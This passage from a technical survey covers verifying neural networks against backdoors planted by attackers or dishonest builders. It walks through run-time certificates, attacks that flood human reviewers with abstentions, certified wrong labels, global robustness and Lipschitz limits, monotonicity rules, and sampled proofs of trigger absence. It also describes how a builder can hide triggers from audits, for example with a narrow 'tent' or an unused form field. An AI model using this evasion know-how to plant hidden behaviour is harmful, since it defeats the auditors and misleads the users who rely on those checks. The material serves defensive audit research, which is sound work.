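Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a network to classify an input. If the system abstains and defers to a person on 95% of inputs instead of 5%, the average time per input rises from 51 to 951 times what the network alone needs. In one example, an app store scans submissions for malware and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. An attacker who puts the trigger in a widely used software library could overwhelm the reviewers and delay everyone's updates. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load.

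A large rise in abstentions is at least easy to see. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a different kind of monitor, for software agents that schedule machine maintenance, which passes implausible predictions to a person. Its operator sets a limit on the average share of false alarms. With the limit at 5%, the monitor escalated 2.7% of clean cases in tests on engine data. An operator who knows the normal rate would notice if most cases suddenly needed a person, but probably wouldn't notice an attacker who used the trigger once a week.

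Lorenz and colleagues also tried three existing defences against backdoors. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean data and then retrains the network a little. After it removed 75% of the neurons in one layer, the share of triggered digits with a certificate rose from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for clean digits. Neural Cleanse looks for a small change that sends every image to the same label, but found nothing unusual. Trojan network detection, which looks for inputs that make some of the network's outputs abnormally strong, also missed the backdoor. Both detectors search for a label that the attacker favours, which an attack on the certificates doesn't need.

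Auditing with a larger radius gives a partial defence. If the network gives one label to everything within 2ε of x, then for any input within ε of x, the whole ε-ball around that input also gets that label. A complete verifier will certify every such input, so no change to x of size ε or less can force an abstention. The white patch is a much larger change, so this check would not have helped in these experiments.

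The attacker may also be the organisation that runs the system. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, consider a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains the network to report low confidence for those applicants while still favouring the correct label, and the system sends them to a long manual review. The applicants' own characteristics cause the low confidence, so nobody has to add a trigger. This system abstains based on the network's confidence rather than a certificate, but the lender could exploit certificates in the same way.

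Certificates even make this easier, because a very small harmful region can block many of them. If the tent in the loan example were so narrow that the network wrongly refused only a range of ratings 0.01 wide, a run-time check of radius 0.5 would still abstain on a range 1.01 wide, about a tenth of all ratings. In any number of dimensions, a single input with a different label prevents certification of every input within ε of it.

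Rabanser and colleagues detect the lender's trick by comparing confidence with accuracy. If the network is right 95% of the time about a group of applicants but reports only 60% confidence, somebody may have lowered the confidence on purpose. The comparison needs reference data that include the targeted group, so an auditor who doesn't know which group that is must again hope the sample includes it.

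### Wrong answers with valid certificates

Poisoning can harm the victim even when the verifier still certifies most triggered inputs. In one row of the table above, with poisoned data and certified training at a radius of 0.05, the verifier certified 93.6% of the triggered digits. But accuracy on triggered digits, averaged over the networks trained at different radii, was only 8.8%, about what guessing would give, so most of those certificates must have been for wrong labels. A system with run-time checks would have returned the wrong labels instead of abstaining, which is worse for the victim in most uses.

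Lorenz and colleagues suspect that the cause is certified training, which rewards the network for a wide margin between the chosen label and the others. When the poisoned examples have random labels, the network can get that reward by scoring an arbitrary label far above the rest. These attackers weren't trying to get certificates for wrong labels, and a builder who was could presumably do at least as well.

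Certified errors are also possible when nobody has tampered with the network. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images to make honestly trained, published networks give them wrong labels with strong certificates. The changes were larger than the certified radius but smooth enough to look natural. In one case, a network labelled an altered picture of a black swan "hook".

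Some of their tests used randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common label. The more the copies agree, the larger the certified radius, which is guaranteed only with high probability. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger certified radii on average than natural ones at all four noise levels, for example 0.65 against 0.47. On ImageNet, the two averages were nearly equal at the lowest noise level, and the altered images had smaller radii at the higher two, for example 0.38 against 0.61. The ImageNet search covered only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels, so a fuller search might have found altered images with larger radii.

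They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a certified training method based on bound propagation. This table gives the averages for the larger networks.

| L∞ radius | Natural images: right label, with certificate | Altered images: wrong label, with certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 46% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 29% | 33% |

On these networks, the attack obtained certificates for wrong labels slightly more often than natural images received them for right ones. Ghiasi and colleagues stress that every certificate was still true. The network gave the same label to all images near the certified one, which is what a certificate guarantees.

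### Can the radius reveal an attack?

Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate does not distinguish a clean input from an attacked one. Local robustness depends only on how the network treats the input that arrived and its neighbours, so the verifier has no information about where the input came from. The logic is hard to dispute, and the altered images above support it.

A certificate might still be useful as a statistical clue to whether a label is correct. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, proposed measuring the robustness radius of each input and rejecting inputs whose radius is small. They had noticed that correctly labelled inputs tend to be much further from a change of label than misclassified ones.

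One test on an MNIST network with 98.6% accuracy used 100 correctly labelled digits, 100 ordinary mistakes and 100 adversarial examples of each of four kinds. Rejecting every input with an L∞ radius below 0.01 removed 75% of the ordinary mistakes and at least 95% of each kind of adversarial example, but also 3% of the correctly labelled digits. The check did worse on a CIFAR-10 network with 74% accuracy, where adversarial examples from one fast, simple attack had an average radius of 0.0017, the same as correctly labelled images.

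More recent work supports the pattern for ordinary mistakes. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, estimated the radius with a quick attack instead of a verifier and found that misclassified images had smaller radii for several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For one network, the median radius was about five times as large for correctly classified images as for misclassified ones. A randomly chosen correctly classified image has a larger radius than a randomly chosen misclassified one about 83% of the time.

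Nobody had deliberately given any of these mistakes a large radius. Liu and colleagues worried that an attacker who knew about the check could look for adversarial examples with large radii, but believed that accurate networks would have very few. Ghiasi and colleagues found many on networks trained to resist attack. With the less restricted version of their method, they found one for every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test image they tried, excluding those on which the smoothed classifier abstained.

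Liu and colleagues also suggested stopping informed attackers by checking that the radii of recent inputs follow a normal distribution. An attacker would then have to match the whole distribution as well as exceed the threshold. But for 9 of their 34 networks, the radii failed a standard test for normality even on correctly labelled inputs.

A dishonest builder has more control than an attacker who must work with a finished network. An honest network's mistakes tend to lie close to a border between labels because they are near misses, but planted behaviour doesn't share this tendency. Yan and Weng developed a training method that pulls mistakes closer to the border so that they are easier to detect. A dishonest builder could try to train the network to push them farther away.

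Rejecting inputs whose certified radius is below a threshold is the same as abstaining when there is no certificate at that radius. In the loan example, a threshold of 0.5 catches everyone affected by the tent, because no rating in the harmful interval is more than about 0.15 from its edge. It misses an applicant rated 4.5 when the network approves everyone above 3.7, because that approval has a radius of 0.8. The check is useful against natural errors and narrow harmful regions, but a large radius is not evidence that the builder is honest.

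### Choosing a radius for everyday use

These results favour a large run-time radius, because a planted region then has to be wide before any input in it can get a certificate. But a large radius also makes the system abstain more often on ordinary inputs.

Speed matters too, since the verifier has to finish before the answer is due. Brau and colleagues consider complete verification too slow for real-time use on any network of interesting size. For Liu and colleagues, a complete check at a single radius took 11 seconds on average, on a network with only about 100 neurons. An incomplete check took less than a second on the same network, and roughly two seconds on the CIFAR-10 networks. Randomized smoothing works with large modern networks, but *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that it has to run the network many times for each input. (Networks with a known Lipschitz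 constant need only one run.)

The competition results for CIFAR-10 suggest how often a run-time system would abstain without any attack. At a radius of 2/255, the network labelled 16.5% of test images incorrectly, and the verifier did not have to check those. Another 17.5% of test images were labelled correctly, but the verifier failed to certify them. A run-time system would therefore abstain on between 17.5% and 34% of images, depending on how many of the mislabelled ones it certified. For the network trained for a radius of 8/255, the range is 22% to 65%, and checking each image could take up to 1,000 seconds.

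## What do properties stated over the whole input space rule out?

Run-time certificates protect one input at a time, and the builder still decides how the network behaves on all other inputs. An auditor could instead ask for one proof, completed before anyone uses the network, that covers all possible inputs, including photographs nobody has taken yet. Seeing the whole test set would then give the builder no advantage.

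No useful classifier is locally robust at every point in its input space. Suppose a network gives x one label and y another. The straight line from x to y can be divided into steps no longer than ε. If the network were locally robust at every point on the line, no step could change the label, so x and y would have the same label. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, also conclude that requiring local robustness everywhere forces a network to give every input the same label. Even the honest loan classifier fails this requirement, because ratings of 4.9 and 5.1 need different labels. A global robustness property therefore has to make some exception for the borders between labels.

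### Making room for borders

Katz and colleagues limited how far the scores may move instead of fixing the label. If s_i(x) is the network's score for label i, their global property is

$$\text{for all } x, x' \text{ and } i: \quad \|x-x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |s_i(x)-s_i(x')| \le \beta.$$

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object that users of a classifier care about its label, which this property doesn't mention. It does protect the label indirectly. If no score moves by more than β, the lead of the top label over any other shrinks by at most 2β, so every input with a score margin above 2β keeps its label. (The loan classifier has only one score, and its margin is the distance of that score from zero. A margin above β is then enough.)

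Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, keep the labels but add an extra one, ⊥, which means that the system rejects the input. They require

$$\text{for all } x, x': \quad \|x-x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; N(x)=N(x') \;\text{ or }\; N(x)=\bot \;\text{ or }\; N(x')=\bot.$$

The property allows two inputs within ε of each other to have different labels only if the system rejects at least one of them. Any system that certifies each input at run time with radius ε/2, and rejects those it can't certify, has this property, whichever network it uses. A system that rejects everything also has it, as Leino and colleagues note. The property is therefore weak evidence about the builder unless the auditor also knows how many ordinary inputs the system rejects.

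Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen require a stable label only where the network is confident. With m(x) for the score margin at x, their property is

$$\text{for all } x, x': \quad \|x-x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; m(x)\ge\delta \;\Rightarrow\; N(x')=N(x).$$

A larger δ leaves fewer inputs for the property to cover, so they look for the smallest δ at which it holds. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea but measures confidence with softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With two labels, a confidence of κ corresponds to a margin of ln(κ/(1−κ)), so 90% confidence is a margin of about 2.2 and 99% is about 4.6.

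The tent in the loan classifier affects all three properties, even though it lies between the ratings that the auditor checked. The table compares the two networks at ε = 0.5.

| Quantity | Honest network | Network with the tent |
|---|---|---|
| Largest score change between ratings up to 0.5 apart | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Ratings that a run-time check of radius 0.25 rejects | 5% | 13% |
| Smallest valid margin threshold δ | about 0.5 | about 3.64 |
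| Ratings with a margin above that threshold | 90% | 27% |

The threshold of 3.64 comes from the right-hand edge of the harmful region, at 8.14. An applicant rated 8.64 has a score of 3.64 and is still within 0.5 of an applicant the network wrongly refuses.

In the last row of the table, multiplying every score by 0.1 leaves all the labels unchanged but makes every margin ten times smaller. If the auditor fixes the threshold in advance, a builder can shrink the scores until no input's margin reaches it, and the property then holds because it applies to no inputs. The auditor therefore has to measure how many ordinary inputs have margins above the threshold, using fresh samples.

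Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider the 2024 confidence property too strict. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels changes the label to "cat" with 60% confidence. The 2024 property counts this as a violation. Their symmetric version counts it only if both confidences are above the threshold, reasoning that a sensible system would reject the weak answer. If the system does reject every answer below the threshold, the symmetric version is Leino and colleagues' property with low confidence as the reason for rejection. A small trigger can still do harm if the system acts on weak answers.

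### Comparing two runs of the network

In a local check, the auditor knows the input's label, so one altered input with a different label is a counterexample. A global property has no fixed reference input. Boetius and Leue point out that only a pair of inputs can then violate it, and that the verifier has to compare two runs of the network.

The usual method analyses two copies of the network side by side. The first copy receives x and the second receives x + τ, where every entry of τ lies between −ε and ε. The verifier searches for an x and a τ that break the property. This is harder than a local check because the combined network is twice as large and x can be anywhere in the input space.

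Boetius and Leue show how verifiers made for local properties can also check properties stated over the whole input space. To the network being checked, they attach a small hand-built network that turns a box of free numbers into linked pairs of inputs, and another that returns a non-negative number exactly when the two outputs satisfy the property. The verifier then only has to prove that the combined network's output is never negative.

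Bound propagation gives poor results on two copies unless it keeps track of how they are related. Take the honest score x − 5 and two ratings no more than 0.5 apart. If the verifier bounds each copy separately, each score lies between −5 and 5, so the difference could be anything from −10 to 10. The 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues avoids this by writing both inputs with a shared part:

$$x = 5 + 4.75a + 0.25b, \qquad x' = 5 + 4.75a + 0.25b',$$

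where a, b and b′ each range from −1 to 1. These formulas produce exactly the pairs of ratings between 0 and 10 that differ by at most 0.5. When the verifier subtracts one score from the other, the shared part cancels and leaves 0.25(b − b′), which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Their tool, TwoSafe, carries such a description of the difference through every layer. If the result is too imprecise, it splits the range of a, b or b′ and tries again.

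Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tool, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest valid δ with mixed-integer programming, an optimization method that handles both on/off and continuous variables. Each ReLU in each copy of the network gets an on/off variable for its state. The solver looks for the pair of inputs that breaks the property with the largest margin. Every pair it finds that breaks the property gives a lower limit on δ, and every region it eliminates reduces the upper limit. If it runs out of time, the auditor still knows that δ lies between the two limits, so inputs with margins above the upper limit are safe and some input with a margin at the lower limit isn't.

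VHAGaR can also restrict the property to particular mistakes. For example, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen suggest that a designer might tolerate a label changing from dog to cat but not from dog to truck. An auditor could use this to focus on the label changes that would do the most damage.

### A limit on the slope

A Lipschitz constant limits the slope of the scores everywhere at once. For a single score s, it is a number K such that

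$$|s(x)-s(x')| \le K\,\|x-x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

In the loan classifier, the honest scores are 2.5 and 3.5 at ratings 7.5 and 8.5, the edges of two certified perturbation sets. For the network to refuse anyone in between, the score has to fall by at least 2.5 to reach zero and then rise by at least 3.5. That is a total change of at least 6 over a distance of 1, so the slope must reach at least 6 somewhere. If the auditor can prove that K is below 6, the network wrongly refuses nobody rated between 7.5 and 8.5, even though nobody checked those ratings. The auditor could not prove this for the network with the tent, which has a slope of 21.

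The same limit is less useful in the gap between 3.5 and 6.5, where the label should change. The intended scores at the edges of the gap are −1.5 and 1.5. With K = 5, the score could first reach zero anywhere between 3.8 and 6.2. With K = 1, the score must rise by 3 over a distance of 3, so it must follow the straight line that crosses zero at 5.

A network's slope and margins are informative only when compared with each other, because a builder can shrink both together and a large margin can vanish over a short distance if the slope is steep. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with two networks and one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 that fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07, while a network with a limited slope had a certified radius of about 0.24.

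A verifier can compute an upper bound on K by multiplying the constants of the layers. In the L2 norm, a layer's constant is the most by which its weights can stretch any vector, and ReLUs have a constant of at most 1. The resulting bound can be far too high. The tent network's first layer passes on x and three shifted copies of it, with weights (1, 1, 1, 1), so its constant is 2. The output layer has weights (1, −20, 40, −20), so its constant is √2401 = 49. The product is 98, although the network's true constant is 21. Because the product is never lower than the true constant, an auditor who relies on it may reject a network that meets the required limit on K, but will never accept one that exceeds it.

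Designers can build a network so that the bound is much tighter. Many use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so every layer has a constant of exactly 1. Hu and colleagues adjust the training steps to keep the matrices orthogonal throughout. An auditor who has the weights can check this without trusting the training, by multiplying each square matrix by its transpose and confirming that the result is the identity matrix.

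Once K is known, a certificate takes a single run of the network. If the whole list of scores moves by at most K times the L2 distance between two inputs, the network is locally robust at x within

$$\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,K}.$$

The factor √2 is there because the margin is the difference between two scores, which can move in opposite directions. Leino and colleagues build this check into the network as an extra score for ⊥. If j is the top label and K_i limits the slope of label i's score, the extra score is

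$$s_\bot(x) = \max_{i\ne j}\big\{s_i(x)+(K_i+K_j)\,\varepsilon\big\}.$$

The score for ⊥ is the highest score that any other class could reach, plus the most that the top score could lose. If it exceeds the top score, the network returns ⊥. Training treats ⊥ as a wrong answer, which pushes the network towards gentler slopes and wider margins.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a certifier of this kind that computes the Lipschitz bounds once and reuses them for every input, which takes little enough computation for everyday use. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports certifying inputs in milliseconds each, including a full test set of 500,000 physics measurements.

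A dishonest builder can add the tent without losing any of the auditor's four local certificates, but the tent shrinks certificates based on a global constant, because that constant has to allow for the steepest slope anywhere. At a rating of 9, the score is 4 with or without the tent, but the certified radius drops from 4/1 = 4 to 4/21, or about 0.19. No score on the altered network is further than 5 from zero, so the builder can't add the tent and still get a certificate of radius 0.5 at any rating.

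One objection to certified training is that a builder can add a tent afterwards. An auditor can detect any tent steep enough to matter by recomputing the constant from the delivered weights.

In principle, an honest builder can accept a global limit on slope and still certify the same finite set of inputs. Leino and colleagues prove that if slopes measured near each input are enough to certify the inputs, another classifier gives them the same labels and has a global Lipschitz constant small enough to certify them all. In that classifier, the score grows steadily with distance from the nearest decision boundary. The researchers add that training may not find such a network, and that the computed bound may be too loose even if it does.

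### Stable but wrong

A proof of global robustness rules out small triggers at every confident input, including untested ones, but it doesn't show that the confident answers are right. For example, the network that approves everyone rated above 3.7 can use the score x − 3.7, which has a slope of 1 everywhere and does exactly as well as the honest score on every row of the earlier table.

That network makes mistakes about ordinary applicants, so testing with correct labels would expose it. A builder can avoid this by putting the harmful region far from the data, for instance in a form field that is zero on every genuine application. Call that field z, and let it hold any number from 0 to 10. The builder supplies the score

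$$s(x,z) = \max(x,z) - 5 = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(z-x) - 5.$$

On genuine applications z is zero, so the score is x − 5 and the network matches the honest one. The table shows what happens to an applicant rated 2, who should be refused, as z increases.

| Value of z | Score | Result with a margin threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | refuse |
| 4 | −1 | refuse |
| 4.8 | −0.2 | reject, margin too low |
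| 5.2 | 0.2 | reject, margin too low |
| 6 | 1 | approve |
| 9 | 4 | approve |

Anyone who knows to enter 9 gets a loan, whatever their rating. Yet changing x and z by up to 0.5 each never moves the score by more than 0.5, so the largest score change and the smallest valid δ are the same as for the honest network. The Lipschitz constant is still 1. Global robustness requires only a band of low-margin inputs between the confident refusals and the confident approvals, and this network has one.

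Images leave much more room for such a band. Putting the white 5 by 5 patch on a black area changes the image by 8.66 in L2 norm, and a Lipschitz limit would rule out misbehavior on the patched image only if the certified radius at the original photograph were at least 8.66.

A slope limit also doesn't stop a builder from choosing how a network behaves far from the checked inputs. Brau and colleagues report a theorem showing that single-output networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, built from ReLUs and shortcut connections between layers, can approximate every function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a closed, bounded region. This theorem serves the same purpose here as Baader and colleagues' theorem did for local certificates. An auditor who imposes the limit rules out steeper functions, but the builder can still approximate any function within it, including max(x, z) − 5.

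### Rules about right answers

To rule out gentle misbehaviour, the auditor has to specify something about which answers are right. This is possible when the inputs have a known meaning. For example, a bank knows that a better credit rating should never hurt an applicant, even if it can't write down the ideal lending rule.

That rule is an example of monotonicity. A score is monotone in input i if raising that input alone never lowers the score:

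$$x'_i \ge x_i \;\text{ and }\; x'_j = x_j \text{ for all } j\ne i \;\Rightarrow\; s(x') \ge s(x).$$

Boetius and Leue express several global properties in a form that existing verifiers can check. One is monotonicity, in the version where an output may not increase as an input increases. Their printed formula also lets the other inputs differ, which would make the property too strict. The formula above holds those inputs fixed, as is usual.

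Monotonicity rules out the tent, however narrow or gentle it is, because the score would have to fall before it rose again. It also extends each local check beyond its perturbation set. Since the network refuses everyone in the set that ends at 3.5 and approves everyone in the set that begins at 6.5, it must also refuse everyone below the first set and approve everyone above the second. The four certificates alone cover 40% of the ratings, and adding monotonicity raises this to 70%. In the remaining gap, the label can change only once, but the builder can still choose where.

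The rule also works on other fields, including the requested amount, where the firm in Goldwasser and colleagues' example hid its trigger. If the bank requires that asking for more money never helps, each applicant has a single amount above which the network refuses. No pattern of final digits can then turn a refusal into an approval, because that would require the answer to switch back and forth as the amount rises.

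Fairness properties forbid the network to use certain information. Athavale and colleagues' 2024 paper divides an input into a sensitive part a, such as age or gender, and the rest, b. A network is globally fair if

$$a\ne a' \;\text{ and }\; \|b-b'\|\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; N(a,b)=N(a',b').$$

When ε is above zero, this property has the same problem at decision boundaries as global robustness, and it is again limited to confident inputs. When ε = 0, it means that changing only the sensitive part of an input never changes the label, which a useful classifier can satisfy everywhere.

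The sensitive part doesn't have to be a legally protected characteristic. If the auditor treats the applicant's street as sensitive, the builder can't make the street a trigger. If the auditor treats the unused field z as sensitive, max(x, z) − 5 fails the property, because an applicant rated 2 gets different answers for z = 0 and z = 9. The property doesn't prevent a trigger made from fields that the network may use, such as a combination of income and loan amount that only the builder's friends would enter.

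An output limit restricts the answers that the network may give in some region of inputs:

$$x\in X \;\Rightarrow\; N(x)\in Y.$$

Boetius and Leue use this form for ordinary properties, which concern one run of the network at a time, so the verifier doesn't need a second copy of the network. If the network sets an interest rate or a drug dose, an auditor could use such a limit to keep every output within a safe range, with or without a trigger. A range alone doesn't help with the loan classifier because both of its answers are sometimes right. The bank has to apply the limit to a specific region of inputs, for example by requiring a refusal whenever the rating is below 2, whatever else is on the form.

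The next table shows which rules exclude each of the dishonest loan classifiers.

| Rule | Tent between 7.7 and 8.3 | Approval above 3.7 | Approval through the unused field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant below 6 | excluded | allowed | allowed |
| Better rating never hurts | excluded | allowed | allowed |
| Unused field never matters | allowed | allowed | excluded |
| Rating below 2 means refusal | allowed | allowed | excluded |

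The lower threshold of 3.7 satisfies every rule in the table. To exclude it, the bank would have to require refusals up to a rating of 4 or so, which comes close to writing down the correct lending policy. Each extra rule restricts the builder further but requires the auditor to know more. Very few such rules can be written for photographs. For example, no rule of the form "making this pixel brighter should never make the image less likely to be a cat" is true.

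### What verifiers can handle

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested VHAGaR on small image classifiers for MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, and CIFAR-10, with a three-hour limit for each problem. The average gap between its upper and lower limits on δ was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, an older general-purpose verifier. In one test, the task was to find the highest confidence with which a network could classify an image as a "2" and still switch to "3" when a 3 by 3 square in the centre was blackened. VHAGaR found the exact answer within the time limit, while Marabou's gap was still 86.6.

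They also estimated δ by testing images from a dataset and by testing random images. VHAGaR's lower limits on δ were 9.2 times as high as the first estimate and 25.6 times as high as the second. The samples therefore missed inputs on which the network was far more confident and still changed its answer, which limits how far an auditor can trust checked inputs. Some of the missed inputs may be meaningless noise, because the property covers every possible image. Covering such noise is a drawback for an honest builder, whose network may behave strangely on images no camera would produce, but it helps an auditor worried about triggers, since a trigger can also be noise.

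TwoSafe proves confidence properties for larger networks than the tool from 2024, which handled at most 15 ReLUs. The table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe could prove the property within two hours, and the time it needed. The original version of the property requires the network's confidence to be above the threshold on one of the two inputs, and the symmetric version requires this on both.

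| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Original version | Symmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.5 s) | 0.6 (2 s) |
| Particle detector | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

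The result for the activity network, which guesses from sensor readings whether someone is walking or standing, is the most impressive because the proof covers the network's whole normalized input space. But its training included a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier, and a dishonest builder might leave that penalty out. The ACAS Xu proof covers only a region in which the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds barely vary.

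The radii are also very small. Each input reading of the activity network ranges from −1 to 1, so a radius of 0.001 is 1/2000 of that range. A radius of 2/255 for a colour value is about 16 times larger relative to its range. At the larger radius of 0.01, TwoSafe found a counterexample to the symmetric version at a confidence of 0.6.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, worked on Katz and colleagues' property, the limit on score changes. Their tool, SABRE, splits the problem by whether the difference between the network's two copies at a given node is positive or negative. The networks had about 300 to 9,500 nodes, and the time limits were seven minutes to two hours. Of 817 problems, an existing method without splitting solved 115 and SABRE solved another 204, leaving about 60% unsolved.

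Their results for images are less global than the property's name suggests, because the two inputs had to lie in a small box around one starting image. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, this box extended at most 12/256 in each direction. A proof covers every pair of images inside the box and nothing else, so a builder could hide a tent outside the box just as easily as outside a local perturbation set. The ACAS Xu problems, by contrast, used operating ranges from the original benchmark.

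Of these methods, only Lipschitz bounds currently cover the whole input space for large image classifiers. Hu and colleagues report the following results for their largest networks, which have about half a billion parameters for the two CIFAR datasets and two billion for ImageNet.

| Data | L2 radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
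| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, separate network | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR networks were trained on extra images made by a generative model. Without these images, the best CIFAR-10 network reached 85.0% accuracy and 73.2% certified accuracy at the smallest radius. The best ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the ordinary ImageNet network in Tao and colleagues' tests reached 76%. A Lipschitz limit therefore lowers accuracy by at least 6 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the drop is about 19 points at the small radius and 35 at a radius of 1.

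The small radius offers little protection on an ImageNet photograph, where it converts to an L∞ radius of less than a tenth of one colour step.

Larger networks and more data are still improving these figures. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% by making the layers four times as wide. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

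Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are harder to bound because their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so the slope can grow without limit as the input grows. Brau and colleagues describe several modified kinds of attention that do have a Lipschitz constant, but know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For now, an auditor who insists on a useful global slope limit would have to reject most builders who supply transformers, including honest ones.

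## Can an auditor who has the weights prove that no backdoor exists?

The bank could write a rule against the unused field z because it knew the field should not matter. An auditor usually doesn't know which part of the input the builder chose as the trigger. The auditor can instead ask for a proof that covers every trigger of a given kind, such as every small patch in every position. Researchers have produced such proofs for small image classifiers, under strong assumptions about the trigger. But for some kinds of network, undetectable backdoors limit what any efficient verifier can prove.

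### One patch against many inputs

A patch trigger consists of a position p and a set of pixel values S. Write x[p ← S] for the image x with those values pasted over it. The network has a perfect patch backdoor with target label t if

$$\text{there are } p, S \text{ such that for all } x:\; N(x[p \leftarrow S]) = t.$$

Trigger absence is the opposite property, that every patch fails on at least one input. A local patch certificate starts from a single input x and requires

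$$\text{for all } p, S:\; N(x[p \leftarrow S]) = N(x).$$

A single such certificate, at an input that the network does not label t, proves that no patch works on every input. If 60% of the images outside the target class have certificates, no patch can work on more than 40% of those images.

A network can also be free of triggers without having any local certificates. Suppose the bank's network refuses two applicants, but would approve one if z were between 1 and 2, and the other if z were between 6 and 7. Neither refusal can be certified against changes to z, but no single value of z gets both applicants approved. Proving that no trigger exists can therefore be easier than proving robustness at each input, because a trigger has to work on every input.

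The network with the score max(x, z) − 5 passed the limit on slope but fails this specification, because setting z = 9 gets everyone approved. The tent network and the network with the threshold lowered to 3.7 both satisfy it, because their outputs don't depend on z.

### Proving absence from a few images at a time

Because nobody can try a patch on all possible images, Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, use random samples and allow for triggers that sometimes fail. A patch's success rate is the share of images that it sends to the target label, excluding images that the network mislabels or gives that label without the patch. They aim to show that no patch of a given shape has a success rate of θ or more.

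In each round of the method, the auditor draws K random images and tries to prove that no single patch makes the network label all K as t. A 3 by 3 patch has 26 × 26 = 676 possible positions on a 28 by 28 digit. At each position, the verifier lets the nine pixels under the patch take any value from black to white and keeps the rest of each image fixed. It then uses DeepPoly, a form of bound propagation, to find the conditions the nine values must meet for each image to get the label t.

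If one of the images cannot reach t whatever the nine values are, no patch at that position works on all K images, and the verifier moves to the next position. Otherwise, a solver looks for nine values that meet the conditions for all the images at once. If there are none, the position is safe. If the solver finds some or can't decide, an optimizer searches for a real patch, because DeepPoly's conditions are approximate and can admit values that don't work. The conditions never exclude values that do work, so a round in which every position is safe, called a clean round, proves that no patch works on all K images.

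If a patch with success rate θ exists, it works on all K random images in a round with probability at least θ^K, and such a round cannot be clean. So the share of clean rounds is at most 1 − θ^K. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, θ^K is about 0.59, so at most 41% of rounds can be clean. An auditor who sees a clearly higher share can conclude that no such patch exists.

Pham and Sun decide when to stop with a sequential test, which checks after every round whether the evidence is strong enough. Their settings ask the test to distinguish a clean share of about 0.42 from one of about 0.40, with error rates of 1%. After n rounds, c of them clean, the test accepts that there is no trigger if

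$$\left(\frac{0.3995}{0.4195}\right)^{c}\left(\frac{0.6005}{0.5805}\right)^{n-c} \le \frac{0.01}{0.99}.$$

Each clean round multiplies the left side of the inequality by about 0.95, and each round that isn't clean multiplies it by about 1.03. If all rounds are clean, the inequality first holds at n = 95. The test took 95 rounds for label 0 on a small digit network, so all of them must have been clean. Label 2 took 188 rounds, of which 133 were clean, a share of 71% and still far above 41%.

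When nearly every round is clean, the test is more conservative than an auditor needs. If a trigger with a 90% success rate existed, the probability of six clean rounds in a row would be below 0.5%. An auditor who planned 95 rounds in advance and found them all clean could rule out, with 95% confidence, any trigger that works at least half the time.

The table gives the four settings in the experiments and the fewest rounds in which the test can accept each one.

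| Success rate to rule out | Images per round | Chance that such a trigger beats them all | Fewest rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 59% | 95 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 150 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 33% | 155 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 11% | 206 |

A larger K makes each round easier to pass, because a single patch has to change the labels of more images, but passing is then weaker evidence against a backdoor. With K = 1, each round is an attempt at a local patch certificate, and many of these attempts would fail because a few pixels can often change an image's label.

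### Results on digit networks

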